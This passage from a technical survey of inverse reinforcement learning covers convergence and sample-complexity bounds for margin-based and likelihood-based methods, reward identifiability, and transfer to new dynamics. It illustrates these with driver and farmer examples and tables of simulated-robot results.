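The objective of maximum margin planning is convex, and its penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ makes it curve upwards in every direction. Ratliff and colleagues use this curvature to bound the distance between the current weights and the best ones, $w^*$. Suppose that every step has the same size $\alpha \le 1/\lambda$ and that no subgradient is longer than $C$. Each step then multiplies the squared distance by at most $1-\alpha\lambda$ and adds at most $\alpha^2C^2$, because a step of fixed size can overshoot. After $t$ steps,

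$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 \;\le\; (1-\alpha\lambda)^t\,\|w_0 - w^*\|^2 + \frac{\alpha C^2}{\lambda}.$$

The left-hand term of the bound shrinks by a constant factor per step (linear convergence). The other term does not shrink, so the bound guarantees only that the weights reach a neighbourhood of the minimum.

The driver's original record shows the trade-off between accuracy and speed. With $\lambda = 0.1$, subgradients near the solution have length at most about 2. A step size of 0.01 then guarantees only that the weights end up within 0.63 of the solution, which has length 0.75. A step size of 0.001 reduces this distance to 0.2, but the algorithm takes about 23,000 steps to make the shrinking term ten times smaller, compared with 2,300 before. These are worst-case figures, and the weights may get closer sooner.

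If the step size at iteration $t$ is $r/t$ for some constant $r$, the weights converge to the minimum itself, but at a sublinear rate, so each further digit of accuracy takes many more iterations than the last.

Ratliff and colleagues also analyse a robot that learns from one map at a time. It plans a path, sees the expert's path and updates its weights with a step of size $1/(i\lambda)$ on the $i$th map. Suppose that the features in each state have length at most 1 and that some fixed weights $w^*$ would have met every margin on every map. The total task loss of the robot's plans over $n$ maps is then at most

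$$\frac{1+\ln n}{\lambda} + n\lambda\|w^*\|^2.$$

The best choice of $\lambda$ makes this $2\|w^*\|\sqrt{n(1+\ln n)}$. The published bound omits the factor of 2, which does not affect the growth rate. If $w^*$ has length 1, the bound per map is 0.47 over 100 maps and 0.06 over 10,000, so the average loss tends to zero.

The bound does not depend on the number of states because the required margin grows with the task loss. If every wrong path needed the same margin, the bound would be much weaker and would grow with the size of the map. Choosing the best $\lambda$ requires knowing $n$ and the length of $w^*$ in advance. An inconsistent expert breaks the assumption that some weights meet every margin, and the guarantee then only limits the robot's loss to a multiple of the best achievable loss. This multiple is larger when the margin is small.

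### Matching the expert's performance

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm also has a guarantee on the number of rounds. With $d$ features between 0 and 1, its margin falls to the tolerance $\epsilon$ after a number of rounds of order at most

$$\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}.$$

Abbeel and Ng also bound the number of demonstrations that the algorithm needs. If the absolute values of the expert's true weights sum to at most 1, the learned policy performs within $\epsilon$ of the expert with probability $1-\delta$, provided the learner has at least

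$$\frac{2d}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. With ten features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible return, a 95 per cent guarantee takes about 12,000 demonstrations. Halving the tolerance takes four times as many, so the error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ demonstrations.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a similar guarantee for min-max IRL, in which the learner's policy is soft-optimal. Their bound has an extra term proportional to the temperature, because an agent with an entropy bonus gives up some reward to act more randomly.

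### Separating the expert's choices from luck

For likelihood-based methods, convexity depends on how the loss treats chance outcomes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this by splitting the return of a demonstration into parts. They consider tasks with $T$ steps and no discounting. At temperature $\beta$, the soft-optimal policy satisfies

$$-\beta\log\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t) = V_t(s_t) - r_t(s_t,a_t) - \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

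Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the value of the state that actually followed and the value expected beforehand:

$$\delta_t = V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

It is positive when the agent is lucky. Replacing the expected value by $V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \delta_t$ and summing over the steps cancels every value except the one at the start, which leaves

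$$-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t) \;=\; \Big[J^*(r) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\delta_t.$$

Here $J^*(r)$ is the best achievable return including the entropy bonus, and $\delta_0$ is the effect of chance in the starting state. The left-hand side is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, multiplied by the temperature. The bracketed term is the min-max loss.

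Luck comes from how the environment responds after the expert acts, so it averages zero under any policy. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood and min-max IRL therefore choose the same reward. With finite data, good and bad luck usually do not cancel exactly, so the two methods can disagree. If each action has only one possible outcome, there is no luck after the start and the two methods agree.

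Behaviour cloning fits the same framework. For any policy $p$, the reward $\beta\log p(a \mid s)$ makes $p$ soft-optimal and gives every state a value of zero. The luck term is therefore zero, so cloning a policy by maximum likelihood is the same as min-max IRL over rewards of this form, even for a finite record with random outcomes.

### Why random outcomes can make the likelihood nonconvex

The min-max loss is convex because $J^*(r)$ is a maximum of functions that are linear in the reward, and the demonstration's return is also linear in the reward. The luck term adds the value of one state and subtracts the average value of several states. Values are convex in the reward, so subtracting them can make the total non-convex.

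Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, $x$ and $y$, and a temperature of 1. The agent starts in $x$. A safe action takes it to $y$, and a gamble takes it to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. On its second and last move, the agent can accept a reward of $\theta_x$ in $x$ or $\theta_y$ in $y$, or decline and receive nothing. In the only demonstration, the expert gambles, lands in $y$ and accepts. The table shows the two parts of the demonstration's negative log-likelihood for three candidate rewards, the middle one being halfway between the others.

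| $(\theta_x, \theta_y)$ | Min-max loss | Luck | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| (−1, 3) | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| (−4, 2) | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

The negative log-likelihood is higher at the halfway point than at either end, so it is not convex. A learner that starts on the wrong side of this ridge may never cross it. The min-max loss is lowest at the halfway point and has no such ridge.

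Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, prove that when the reward is linear, the expected log-likelihood over all the trajectories the expert might produce is concave, so its negative is convex. This does not contradict the example, which uses a single recorded trajectory, because the effects of chance average out only in the expectation.

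Their algorithm also avoids the problem on finite data. It follows the usual difference between demonstrated and expected features. When outcomes are random, this difference is the negative gradient of the min-max loss, not the gradient of the recorded actions' likelihood. For a linear reward, the algorithm therefore still performs gradient ascent on a concave function, although it may reach a different reward from the one that makes the recorded actions most probable.

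### How quickly the estimate improves

For min-max IRL with a linear reward, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound on the excess loss that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for IRL shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Ten times as many demonstrations therefore make the new bound ten times smaller, instead of about three times smaller.

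The faster rate comes from the curvature of the loss. If $\Delta$ is the error in the demonstrated feature averages, the loss on the recorded demonstrations differs from the expected loss only by the linear term $\theta^\top\Delta$. This term moves the minimum by a distance roughly proportional to the size of $\Delta$. Near the minimum, the loss grows with the square of distance, so the excess loss is proportional to the square of that size. Since $\Delta$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the excess loss shrinks as $1/n$. Most of the proof shows that the curvature changes slowly enough near the minimum for this argument to hold.

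The errors in the weights themselves still shrink only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The theorem measures their square, giving more weight to directions in which the loss curves sharply:

$$(\hat\theta-\theta_*)^\top H\,(\hat\theta-\theta_*) \;\lesssim\; \frac{d_*\log(1/\delta)}{n} + \text{a term of order } \frac{1}{n^2},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at its minimum $\theta_*$, and $d_*$ is the effective dimension, which measures how noisy the features are relative to the curvature. If the model of the expert is correct and actions have known outcomes, $d_*$ is the temperature times the number of features.

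For the driver, $H$ is the covariance matrix of the features across the modelled trips. At the fitted weights, time has a variance of 0.36, turns have a variance of 0.45 and the two are uncorrelated. By standard large-sample theory, the weight on time has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{0.36\,n}$. For ten trips this is 0.53, about four times the estimated weight of 0.135, so ten trips cannot establish even the sign of that weight. Putting the estimate two standard errors above zero would take about 600 trips in the same proportions. The sign of the weight on turns is better supported, with an estimate of 0.828 and a standard error of 0.47 for ten trips.

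The theorem assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities, that the demonstrations are independent, that the features are bounded and that the temperature is above zero. The loss must also curve in every direction, which rules out changes to the weights that leave behaviour the same. The expert does not have to visit every state or follow the assumed model. If no reward in the family explains the expert exactly, the estimate approaches the reward in the family with the lowest expected loss.

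The theorem also requires a minimum number of demonstrations, which rises as the curvature falls. This number can become very large for an expert who almost always makes the same choice, the case in which the unpenalised likelihood has no finite maximum. With random outcomes, it may also grow with the square of the number of steps. A second version of the theorem doesn't require a minimum number of demonstrations but has larger constants.

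No method can improve on the $1/n$ rate in general. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, even if the learner already knows the expert's weights to within a small region, for every estimator there is an expert in that region for whom the squared error is at least $c\beta d/n$ with probability one half. The constant $c$ is only about 0.00014, so the result establishes the rate but gives little information about the size of the error. When actions have known outcomes and the model is correct, the upper bound matches this rate up to logarithmic factors.

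Random outcomes make min-max IRL less efficient because its estimate depends on luck as well as on the expert's choices. Suppose an expert chooses between a safe option worth 0 units of some feature and a gamble worth 11 or −9 units with equal probability. The expert doesn't care about the feature, so they pick each option half the time. The likelihood depends only on how often the expert gambles. Min-max IRL matches the average amount of the feature, which depends mostly on how the gambles turned out. At a temperature of 1, the effective dimension is 201 instead of 1, so min-max IRL needs about 201 times as many demonstrations as maximum likelihood for the same accuracy.

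The likelihood would be the better objective for random environments if a learner could always find its maximum. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, when the model is correct, the global maximum has an error of order $d/n$, up to a logarithmic factor, where the error is the distance between the expert's and the learner's distributions over trajectories. But because the likelihood can be nonconvex, they leave open whether any algorithm for random environments is both statistically optimal and practical to run.

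### Alternating policy and reward updates

The algorithm that Zeng and colleagues propose, ML-IRL, replaces the nested loop with a single one that makes one improvement to the policy and then one to the reward:

1. Compute the soft action values $Q$ of the current policy $\pi_k$ under the current reward.
2. Form a new policy $\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s)$ proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$.
3. Sample one trajectory from the demonstrations and one from the new policy.
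4. Add up the discounted derivatives of the reward along each trajectory, and subtract the policy's total from the expert's.
5. Move the reward parameters a distance $\alpha$ times this difference.

The new policy is not optimal for the current reward, because $Q$ is calculated as if the agent will follow the old policy later on. Suppose the driver's weights are $(0.2, 0.5)$ and the old policy takes each road with equal probability at the fork between routes 1 and 2. After one improvement, the new policy takes the shared road at A with a probability of 85.1 per cent, compared with 85.3 per cent for the soft-optimal policy. A second improvement under the same weights would remove the difference, since the driver makes at most two decisions.

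In longer problems, the policy has to keep up with a reward that keeps changing. Let $e_k$ be the largest error in the soft action values at step $k$. Zeng and colleagues show that

$$e_k \;\le\; \gamma\,e_{k-1} + 2L\,\|\theta_k-\theta_{k-1}\|,$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the soft values change with the reward parameters. Each policy improvement multiplies the old error by at most $\gamma$, and each reward update adds a new error proportional to its size. If the reward changes slowly enough, the policy stays close to optimal. This is called a two-timescale method, with the policy on the fast scale and the reward on the slow one. A discount factor close to 1 makes it harder, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ the accumulated error can be 100 times what a single reward update adds.

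For a run of $K$ steps, Zeng and colleagues set the reward step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$. The policy error and the squared length of the likelihood gradient, averaged over the run, then both fall as $1/\sqrt{K}$. Bringing the average squared gradient below $\epsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps. The proof assumes that the derivatives of the reward are bounded and change smoothly, and that the agent's distribution over states settles quickly under any policy.

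If the reward is linear, any point where the gradient is zero is a global maximum. For this case, Zeng and colleagues show in their work on structural estimation that a single-loop algorithm converges to the maximum likelihood estimate at a sublinear rate. If the reward is a neural network, a point where the gradient is zero may be only a local maximum or a flat point.

The convexity of min-max IRL supports another kind of guarantee. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour treat the problem as a repeated game between one player who picks rewards and another who picks policies. A player's regret is how much worse it does over $K$ rounds than the best fixed choice in hindsight. If the set of rewards is convex, the average of the chosen rewards has a loss within

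$$\frac{\text{reward player's regret} + \text{policy player's regret}}{K}$$

of the minimum. Ordinary gradient steps keep the reward player's regret to the order of $\sqrt{K}$. If the policy player does as well, the error falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$. The policy player can achieve this by solving each planning problem almost completely, which brings back the nested loop. Other researchers have proved the same rate for small policy updates in some settings without an entropy bonus.

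### Results on simulated robots

Zeng and colleagues tested ML-IRL on five robot-control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, giving each method a single expert trajectory. They trained one version with a reward that depends on states and actions and another with a reward that depends only on states. Both versions used a few steps of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, instead of exact soft values. The theorem does not cover this substitution.

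The comparison included behaviour cloning and three methods that also learn through interaction. GAIL trains a classifier to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the policy for behaviour that the classifier labels as the expert's. IQ-Learn fits soft action values and derives a reward from them, and f-IRL matches how often the expert visits each state. The table gives the average true return over six random seeds.

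| Task | Cloning | GAIL | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | ML-IRL, states | ML-IRL, states and actions | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 2,816 | 2,981 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 3,302 | 4,176 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 1,113 | 3,961 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 1,154 | 4,363 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 3,016 | 5,227 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

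One of the two ML-IRL versions had the highest score on every task. The better version beat f-IRL by 9 per cent on Ant but by less than 3 per cent on the other tasks, and neither version alone beat f-IRL on all five. Zeng and colleagues could not reproduce IQ-Learn's published results on Ant and Humanoid, so they used the published scores for those tasks. The clearest result is that behaviour cloning failed, because it had too little data. None of the competing methods was margin-based, so the results do not show whether the likelihood or the margin is the better objective.

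The experiments also tested whether the learned reward was useful when the dynamics changed. The expert controlled a four-legged robot, and the learner had to control a version with disabled legs. In the data transfer test, the learner used the original robot's trajectories to infer a reward while training on the disabled robot. In the reward transfer test, it inferred the reward on the original robot and then used that reward to train the disabled one. The comparison also included AIRL, a relative of GAIL designed to recover a reusable reward.

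| Test | IQ-Learn | AIRL | f-IRL | ML-IRL, states | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data transfer | −12 | −5 | 189 | 222 | 320 |
| Reward transfer | −1 | 130 | 156 | 188 | 320 |

ML-IRL did best in both tests, but the robot trained on its transferred reward achieved only 59 per cent of the return it achieved when trained on the true reward. Zeng and colleagues attribute IQ-Learn's failure to its soft action values, which mix the reward with the dynamics of the original robot.

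### Global optimality with a neural network

The guarantee for ML-IRL has two gaps when the reward is a neural network. It ensures convergence only to a stationary point, and it assumes that the learner can compute the soft action values exactly. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) addresses both gaps for a two-layer network. The network passes weighted sums of the inputs through rectified linear units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and averages the results with fixed random signs. A second network of the same form estimates the soft action values.

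The proof requires very wide networks. Each weight in a wide network has so little influence that training can change the output substantially while barely changing any single weight. For such small changes, the output is almost linear in the weights, so the learner can come close to a global optimum, much as it could with a linear reward.

Zhang and colleagues give two algorithms. Both use soft Q-learning, which adjusts the estimated action values from sampled transitions. The nested algorithm updates the reward once per round and runs one more Q-learning step in each round than in the last, so a thousand reward updates take about 500,000 Q-learning steps. The single-loop algorithm takes one Q-learning step per reward update and uses different step sizes so that the value estimates adjust faster than the reward.

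The single-loop algorithm reaches a reward within $\epsilon$ of the global optimum in $O(1/\epsilon^8)$ steps. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies this bound by 256, so it is much too large to guide how long to train. The theorem is more useful as evidence that nonconvexity need not prevent the algorithm from getting close to the global optimum when the network is wide enough.

### Estimating the policy before the reward

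Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, avoid searching over rewards. They estimate the expert's policy directly by penalised maximum likelihood, which is a form of behaviour cloning, and then work out a reward from it. At temperature $\beta$, the rewards that make a policy $\pi$ soft-optimal are those of the form

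$$r_f(s,a) = \beta\log\pi(a \mid s) + f(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s') \mid s,a\big],$$

where $f$ is a function of the state. Belomestny and colleagues choose the $f$ that gives the reward the smallest average square over the states and actions the expert visits. This is a least-squares problem with a unique solution. For the driver's single decision at a temperature of 1, it gives the three routes rewards of 0.39, −0.31 and −1.40. The differences between them are the same as in the maximum likelihood solution, and the average over the ten trips is zero.

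The method finds the reward by projection, which does not amplify errors in the estimated policy. Taking logarithms of the action probabilities can still amplify these errors, so the theorem requires every candidate policy to give each action at least some minimum probability.

The data in this analysis are one long record instead of many independent trajectories. Neighbouring observations resemble each other, so $N$ of them carry about as much information as $N/\tau$ independent ones, where $\tau$ is the mixing time, roughly how long the process takes to forget where it started. If the soft action values have $m$ derivatives and a state consists of $d$ numbers, the squared error in the reward falls, up to logarithmic factors, as

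$$\Big(\frac{\tau}{N}\Big)^{2m/(2m+d)}.$$

With two derivatives, halving this bound takes 2.8 times as much data for two state variables and 11 times as much for ten. For a linear reward with a fixed number of features, the rate is $1/n$, so halving the bound takes only twice as much data. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound that falls at the same rate in $N$ as the smoothness-based bound, for a family of rewards with $f$ held fixed. The slow rate therefore comes from assuming only smoothness, and no other estimator could avoid it.

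The projection requires the transition probabilities and the expert's long-run distribution over states, which a learner may not have. For that case, Belomestny and colleagues approximate the transitions with a finite set of basis functions and solve the least-squares problem from the recorded trajectory. Their two-time-scale algorithm updates the auxiliary averages quickly and the coefficients of $f$ slowly. Adding basis functions reduces the approximation error but increases the number of coefficients to estimate.

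## Which reward is recovered, and whether it transfers

An algorithm can fit the demonstrations as well as possible and still return a reward that fails when conditions change. How much the demonstrations constrain the reward depends on whether the learner treats them as optimal actions or as samples from a known distribution.

Consider a farmer who can eat a sack of grain or plant it. Eating ends the season, and its reward is set to zero. Planting brings an immediate reward $y$, negative if the work is unpleasant, and a harvest worth $z$ one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, planting is worth $y + 0.9z$ more than eating. If the true values are $y = -3$ and $z \approx 4.87$, planting is better by about 1.39.

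### What optimal actions reveal

A farmer who always makes the best choice plants every year. From this the learner can conclude only that $y + 0.9z \ge 0$, which is also true of a farmer who enjoys planting and cares little for the harvest.

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, study the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. Each reward in the set has the form

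$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - A(s,a),$$

where $V$ is any function of the state. The penalty $A(s,a)$ is zero for actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the equivalent formula for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The terms in $V$ are potential shaping, which does not affect behaviour. The penalty is how much worse an unused action would have been, and an expert who never takes the action gives no evidence of its size.

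The set of feasible rewards can be large even when the reward has few parameters. If the driver takes route 1 on every trip, the feasible weights form a wedge covering 108 of the 360 degrees of possible directions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the general case geometrically. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is feasible if no point of the solid lies further in its direction than the expert's visit counts. Requiring the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 fixes their scale but leaves their direction ambiguous.

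*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that additional, imperfect experts can significantly shrink the feasible set when the learner knows a bound on how suboptimal they are. Suppose a neighbour with the same reward always eats the grain, and the learner knows that this gives the neighbour a return at most 2 below the optimum. Then $y + 0.9z$ lies between 0 and 2, whereas the first farmer's behaviour gave no upper limit.

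### How a margin rule chooses from the set

A margin-based learner picks one reward from the feasible set. If it picks the shortest weight vector for which planting wins by at least 1, it returns $y = 0.55$ and $z = 0.50$. This reward explains the farmer's behaviour, but it assigns a positive value to work the farmer dislikes. If the farmer moves to a dry region where half the harvests fail, planting is still better by 0.78 under the learned reward, but eating is better by 0.81 under the true one, so the learner predicts the wrong choice.

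The preference for short vectors also makes the result depend on units. For the driver who always takes route 1, the margin weights are $(-0.33, 0.67)$ if the times are in minutes. If the times are in hours, the solution is about $(-0.0003, 1)$ after conversion back to minutes. The change of units makes a driver who seemed to enjoy being on the road seem almost indifferent to it.

For the record of six, three and one trips, the required margins determine the weights instead. With a margin of 1 between every pair of routes, the weights are $(-0.33, 0.67)$. If the modeller decides that confusing route 3 with another route is twice as bad as confusing routes 1 and 2, the weights become $(0, 1)$. The trips are the same in both cases, so the change comes from how bad the modeller considers each prediction error.

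### What action probabilities add

Suppose instead that the farmer is soft-optimal with a known temperature of 1, and plants in 80 per cent of years. The log ratio of the probabilities gives

$$y + 0.9z = \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.39.$$

The probabilities have turned an inequality into an equation.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove the general result. For a soft-optimal expert with temperature $\beta$, the compatible rewards have the same form as the feasible set, except that $\beta\log\pi(a \mid s)$, which the learner can estimate, replaces the unknown term $-A(s,a)$. Only $V$ remains free, so the reward is determined up to potential shaping. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ entries, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. This leaves $n$ entries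 undetermined, which matches the $n$ free values of $V$.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies of every MDP when the shaping terms are calculated from the state the agent actually reaches next. Cao and colleagues' formula instead uses the expected next state under one set of transition probabilities. If those probabilities change, the same numbers may no longer be valid shaping terms, and the agent's behaviour can change.

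In the farmer example, both $(y, z) = (0, 1.54)$ and $(-3, 4.87)$ satisfy the equation and predict planting in 80 per cent of years. In the dry region, however, planting has an advantage of 0.69 under the first reward and $-0.81$ under the second, so the rewards predict planting in 67 and 31 per cent of years respectively. Because different rewards can fit the same behaviour, Belomestny and colleagues describe their least-squares reward as a canonical representative of the compatible rewards, not as the true one.

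### Flat directions in the loss

The curvature of the loss shows which parts of the reward the data determine. Suppose the learner changes $y$ by $a$ and $z$ by $b$. In the original region, the curvature of the farmer's negative log-likelihood in that direction is

$$0.8 \times 0.2 \times (a + 0.9b)^2 .$$

It is zero when $a = -0.9b$. Raising the value of the harvest by 1 and lowering the reward for planting by 0.9 leaves every choice probability the same, so observing more years in this region cannot separate the two effects.

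Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's fast rates require positive curvature in every direction. They show that two parameter vectors of a linear reward produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ along a flat direction, meaning one with zero curvature. The flat directions are the same at every parameter value, so a learner can look for them before it knows the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) traces them to potential shaping and to rewards in states that the agent cannot reach.

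Along a flat direction, a likelihood-based learner relies on the same kind of arbitrary preference as a margin-based one. With a very small penalty on squared length, it would return $(0.77, 0.69)$ for the farmer. That reward fits the original region perfectly but predicts planting in 75 per cent of years in the dry region, where the true share is 31 per cent.

### Data that pin the reward down

Observing the farmer in the dry region gives a second equation, $y + 0.45z = -0.81$, and solving the two equations together gives the true values. Observing a farmer with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5, who would plant in 36 per cent of years, would also give a second equation. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two soft-optimal experts with the same reward identifies it up to an added constant if their discount factors or transition probabilities differ enough. They differ enough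 exactly when no shaping change, other than a constant one, alters the reward identically in both environments.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on this idea. For two environments with the same discount factor, the condition amounts to a rank test:

$$\operatorname{rank}\big[E - \gamma P_0,\ \ E - \gamma P_1\big] = 2|S| - 1,$$

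where $E$ copies each state's value to all its actions, and $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the transition matrices. The columns of each block span the shaping changes for one environment. The rank falls short of $2|S|$ by 1 because adding a constant is shaping in both.

Restricting the reward can also remove the ambiguity:

- **Rewards that ignore the action.** If the farmer's immediate reward is the same for eating and planting, then $y = 0$ and the original region alone gives $z = 1.54$. The restriction is false for this farmer, however, so it leads to a confident wrong answer. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which such rewards are identifiable.
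- **Rewards that stay the same over time.** When a task has a known last step, the expert's policy changes as the end approaches, which helps separate immediate rewards from future ones. Cao and colleagues require the agent to be able to reach every state at a common time, and its possible action sequences to produce sufficiently varied visits. An environment that forces the agent to alternate between two groups of states fails the test, because the agent cannot change how often it visits each group.

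Observing optimal actions in several environments can also reveal more about the reward. Cao and colleagues cite work by Amin and others showing that, if the environments are suitably chosen, a state-only reward can be identified up to scale and an added constant. The scale remains unknown because optimal actions show only which option is better, not by how much.

### When a learned reward works under new dynamics

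The rank test assumes perfect knowledge of the experts' policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that passing it is not enough when the learner has only demonstrations. In the paper's example, the experts get a reward of 1 in one of two states. In the first training environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action in one state has a slight effect. The environments pass the rank test, yet both experts are nearly optimal under the negative of the true reward, because they can hardly influence the next state. An agent trained on that reversed reward performs poorly in an environment where actions have more effect.

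In the farmer's case, with equal numbers of years from the original and dry regions, the largest curvature is about 41 times the smallest, so the learner needs about 41 times as many years to estimate the least certain combination of $y$ and $z$ as precisely as the most certain one. If only 5 per cent of harvests failed in the second region, the ratio would be about 6,000, even though the two equations would still have a unique solution.

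Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines to larger subspaces. They compare the shaping changes of the two training environments. The smallest angle is always zero because the environments share constant changes, so the second angle, $\omega$, is the informative one. If each expert is within $\hat\epsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, an agent trained on that reward in any new environment loses at most

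$$\frac{\hat\epsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\omega/2)}$$

under the true reward, where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the entropy bonus and the problem. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times larger. The other constants can be enormous. With rewards of at most 1, a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, one factor alone is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The theorem is therefore a better guide to which environments to choose than to how much reward an agent will lose.

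With a single expert, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour guarantee transfer only to environments with similar dynamics. Their bound includes a term that grows with the largest principal angle between the old and new environments, and extra demonstrations do not reduce this term. Their proofs also require an entropy-like bonus that keeps every action's probability above zero. They expect similar guarantees to be difficult without this bonus, unless the learner restricts the reward or makes further assumptions about the feasible set.

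In their gridworld experiments, wind pushed one expert north and another east. Stronger wind increased the second principal angle, and the learned rewards transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged actions.

Villin and colleagues let the learner choose where to observe the expert. After trying each environment in turn, it picks the one with the most curvature in directions where the existing data have little. The error bound falls as $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. A new environment can still depend on directions that none of the training environments reveal, and the error from those directions does not shrink with more data.

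The method was tested on random MDPs with 20 states and five actions, using ten training environments and 100 expert trajectories. The table gives the worst loss of entropy-regularised return over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly different" sets, every pair of training environments differed substantially, while the "mixed" sets also contained similar pairs.

| Method | Evenly different | Mixed |
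|---|---|---|
| IRL, active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With only one training environment, IRL did worse than behaviour cloning, an exception to the usual argument that a reward transfers better than a policy. That argument holds for the true reward, but a learned reward may be arbitrary in the directions that matter in other environments. When IRL used several training environments, it did better than the cloned policy in both columns.

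Actively choosing environments helped little when they were all informative, but much more when some were redundant. In a separate test with 100 mazes, active choice needed 20 trajectories to match the result of cycling through the mazes with 100. It often chose mazes whose goals the expert couldn't reach. An expert who wanders at random in an open maze reveals that the reachable squares all have the same reward.

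In these experiments, the learner had the correct model of the expert, including the temperature. If the temperature is wrong, Villin and colleagues' guarantees gain an error term proportional to how suboptimal the expert is under the assumed model.

### Is the margin a source of bias?

Arora and Doshi write that maximum margin methods introduce a bias into the learned reward, and that the maximum entropy principle avoids it. The examples above support the first part, because the units and the required margins can change the reward without any change in behaviour. Whether the second part holds depends on the expert, because a likelihood-based learner can measure how much better planting is only by assuming a particular relation between that advantage and how often the expert plants.

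Suppose two farmers have the same true reward, $(-3, 4.87)$. One is soft-optimal, and the other picks the better option in 80 per cent of years, however large the difference between the options. Each learner observes both regions. The likelihood-based learner assumes that the expert is soft-optimal with a temperature of 1, while the margin-based learner requires a lead of 1 for the expert's usual choice.

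| Farmer | Years planted, original and dry | Likelihood | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal | 80%, 31% | (−3, 4.87) | (−3, 4.44) |
| Fixed error rate | 80%, 20% | (−4.16, 6.16) | (−3, 4.44) |

For the soft-optimal farmer, maximum likelihood recovers the reward exactly. For the farmer with a fixed error rate, the two methods give the same reward apart from scale, so the choice probabilities add no useful information about the reward's direction. The margin solution is the same for both farmers because it depends only on the usual choice in each region.

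A third region can show whether the noise model is right. If a quarter of harvests fail there, planting is still slightly better than eating. The soft-optimal farmer plants in 57 per cent of years, as the likelihood fit predicts. The farmer with a fixed error rate plants in 80 per cent of years, but the likelihood fit for that farmer predicts 50. The margin weights give the two options equal value there, so they do not predict either farmer's usual choice.

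It is therefore fair to call margin-based methods biased, but maximum likelihood avoids this bias only in reward directions that the data inform, and only if its model of the expert's noise is roughly right. The bias also matters less for maximum margin planning, which aims to reproduce behaviour rather than estimate a true reward.

### Planning with a set of possible rewards

A learner does not have to commit to one reward. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies how to estimate the whole feasible set, which postpones the choice among its members. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, criticise existing methods for picking an arbitrary feasible reward and then acting as if it were the true one. They propose choosing the action, policy or prediction $x$ that has the smallest worst-case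 loss:

$$\min_x\ \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \mathcal{L}(r, x),$$

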